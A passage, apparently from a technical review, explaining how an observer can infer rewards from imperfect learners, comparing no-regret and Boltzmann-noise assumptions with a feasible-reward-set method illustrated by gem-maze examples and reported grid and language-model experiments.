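One assumption is that the learner has *no regret*, meaning that its average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do about as well as the learner by guessing that the learner's last action is best. In problems with one state and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

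But, as with a perfectly rational agent, the observer can't work out how much the other actions are worth. A learner that always chooses the same action has no regret whether the others are worthless or just as good, so no method can tell these cases apart.

The other assumption is that the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that become accurate over time. Its less frequent choices are then informative, because their frequencies reveal the differences in value:

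value of A − value of B = (1 ÷ β) × log(how often it chooses A ÷ how often it chooses B)

If β is 1 and the learner settles into choosing three options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the first is worth 0.69 more than the second, and the second is worth 1.10 more than the third. The paper proves that this method's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner improves fast enough and keeps trying every option. With several states, the same method recovers the values of actions in states the learner visits often enough. It remains a conjecture that an observer can also keep its predicted choice probabilities close to the true ones.

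The guarantee is stronger for Boltzmann noise, but it holds only because the observer knows the exact formula behind the learner's mistakes. If an option was hard to find and the learner rarely chose it for that reason, the observer would conclude that the option was worth little.

An agent that never discovers how to use the far key fits neither assumption, because its average loss doesn't shrink and its estimates don't become accurate. The paper acknowledges that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture bounded rationality, and leaves bounded learners to future work.

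### Limiting the loss without modelling the error

An observer may know how much people lose through their mistakes without knowing why they make them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start from an upper limit on each person's loss. They keep every reward under which the person's behaviour stays within that limit, and call these rewards the feasible reward set. If several people share a reward, the observer keeps only the rewards that fit all of them.

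Suppose that the rewards for the red and yellow gems add up to 1 and that walking carries no penalty. Someone takes the yellow gem, and the observer knows that this person's mistakes never lose them more than 0.2 in reward. Red can then be worth at most 0.6, because yellow would be worth 0.4, which is 0.2 less. In an easier maze, someone else with the same preferences takes the red gem, and their mistakes never lose them more than 0.1. Red must therefore be worth at least 0.45. Taken together, the two choices show that red is worth between 0.45 and 0.6.

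Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never makes the set larger, provided the limits are correct. They also show that the set can come close to the one an optimal agent would give, even if nobody is near optimal, as long as people's behaviour covers enough of the problem.

To test this, they simulated people crossing a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each person knew how to use one portal and planned as if the others weren't there. They measured how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred reward, where 0 would be perfect. The shortfall was 0.389 with one person and 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method, which explains mistakes as noise, improved only from 0.564 to 0.550.

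These people erred because they missed useful options, so the noise model was wrong from the start. The researchers also fixed its β at 1. The comparison therefore shows an advantage over the noise model for this kind of mistake, but it doesn't test a bounded-planner observer.

They found a similar advantage when training a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool. The trained model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method.

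The approach favours neither bounded planning nor Boltzmann noise, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. A constant reward always stays in the set, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates people's behaviour from a policy they assume is much worse.

The observer must also know the limits on people's losses, and for a bounded planner these can be large. Suppose an agent cares only about the red gem but never finds the key. It loses everything it could have gained, so a correct limit would be 1. With that limit, the agent's behaviour is consistent with every possible reward, so the observer learns nothing about which gem it wanted.
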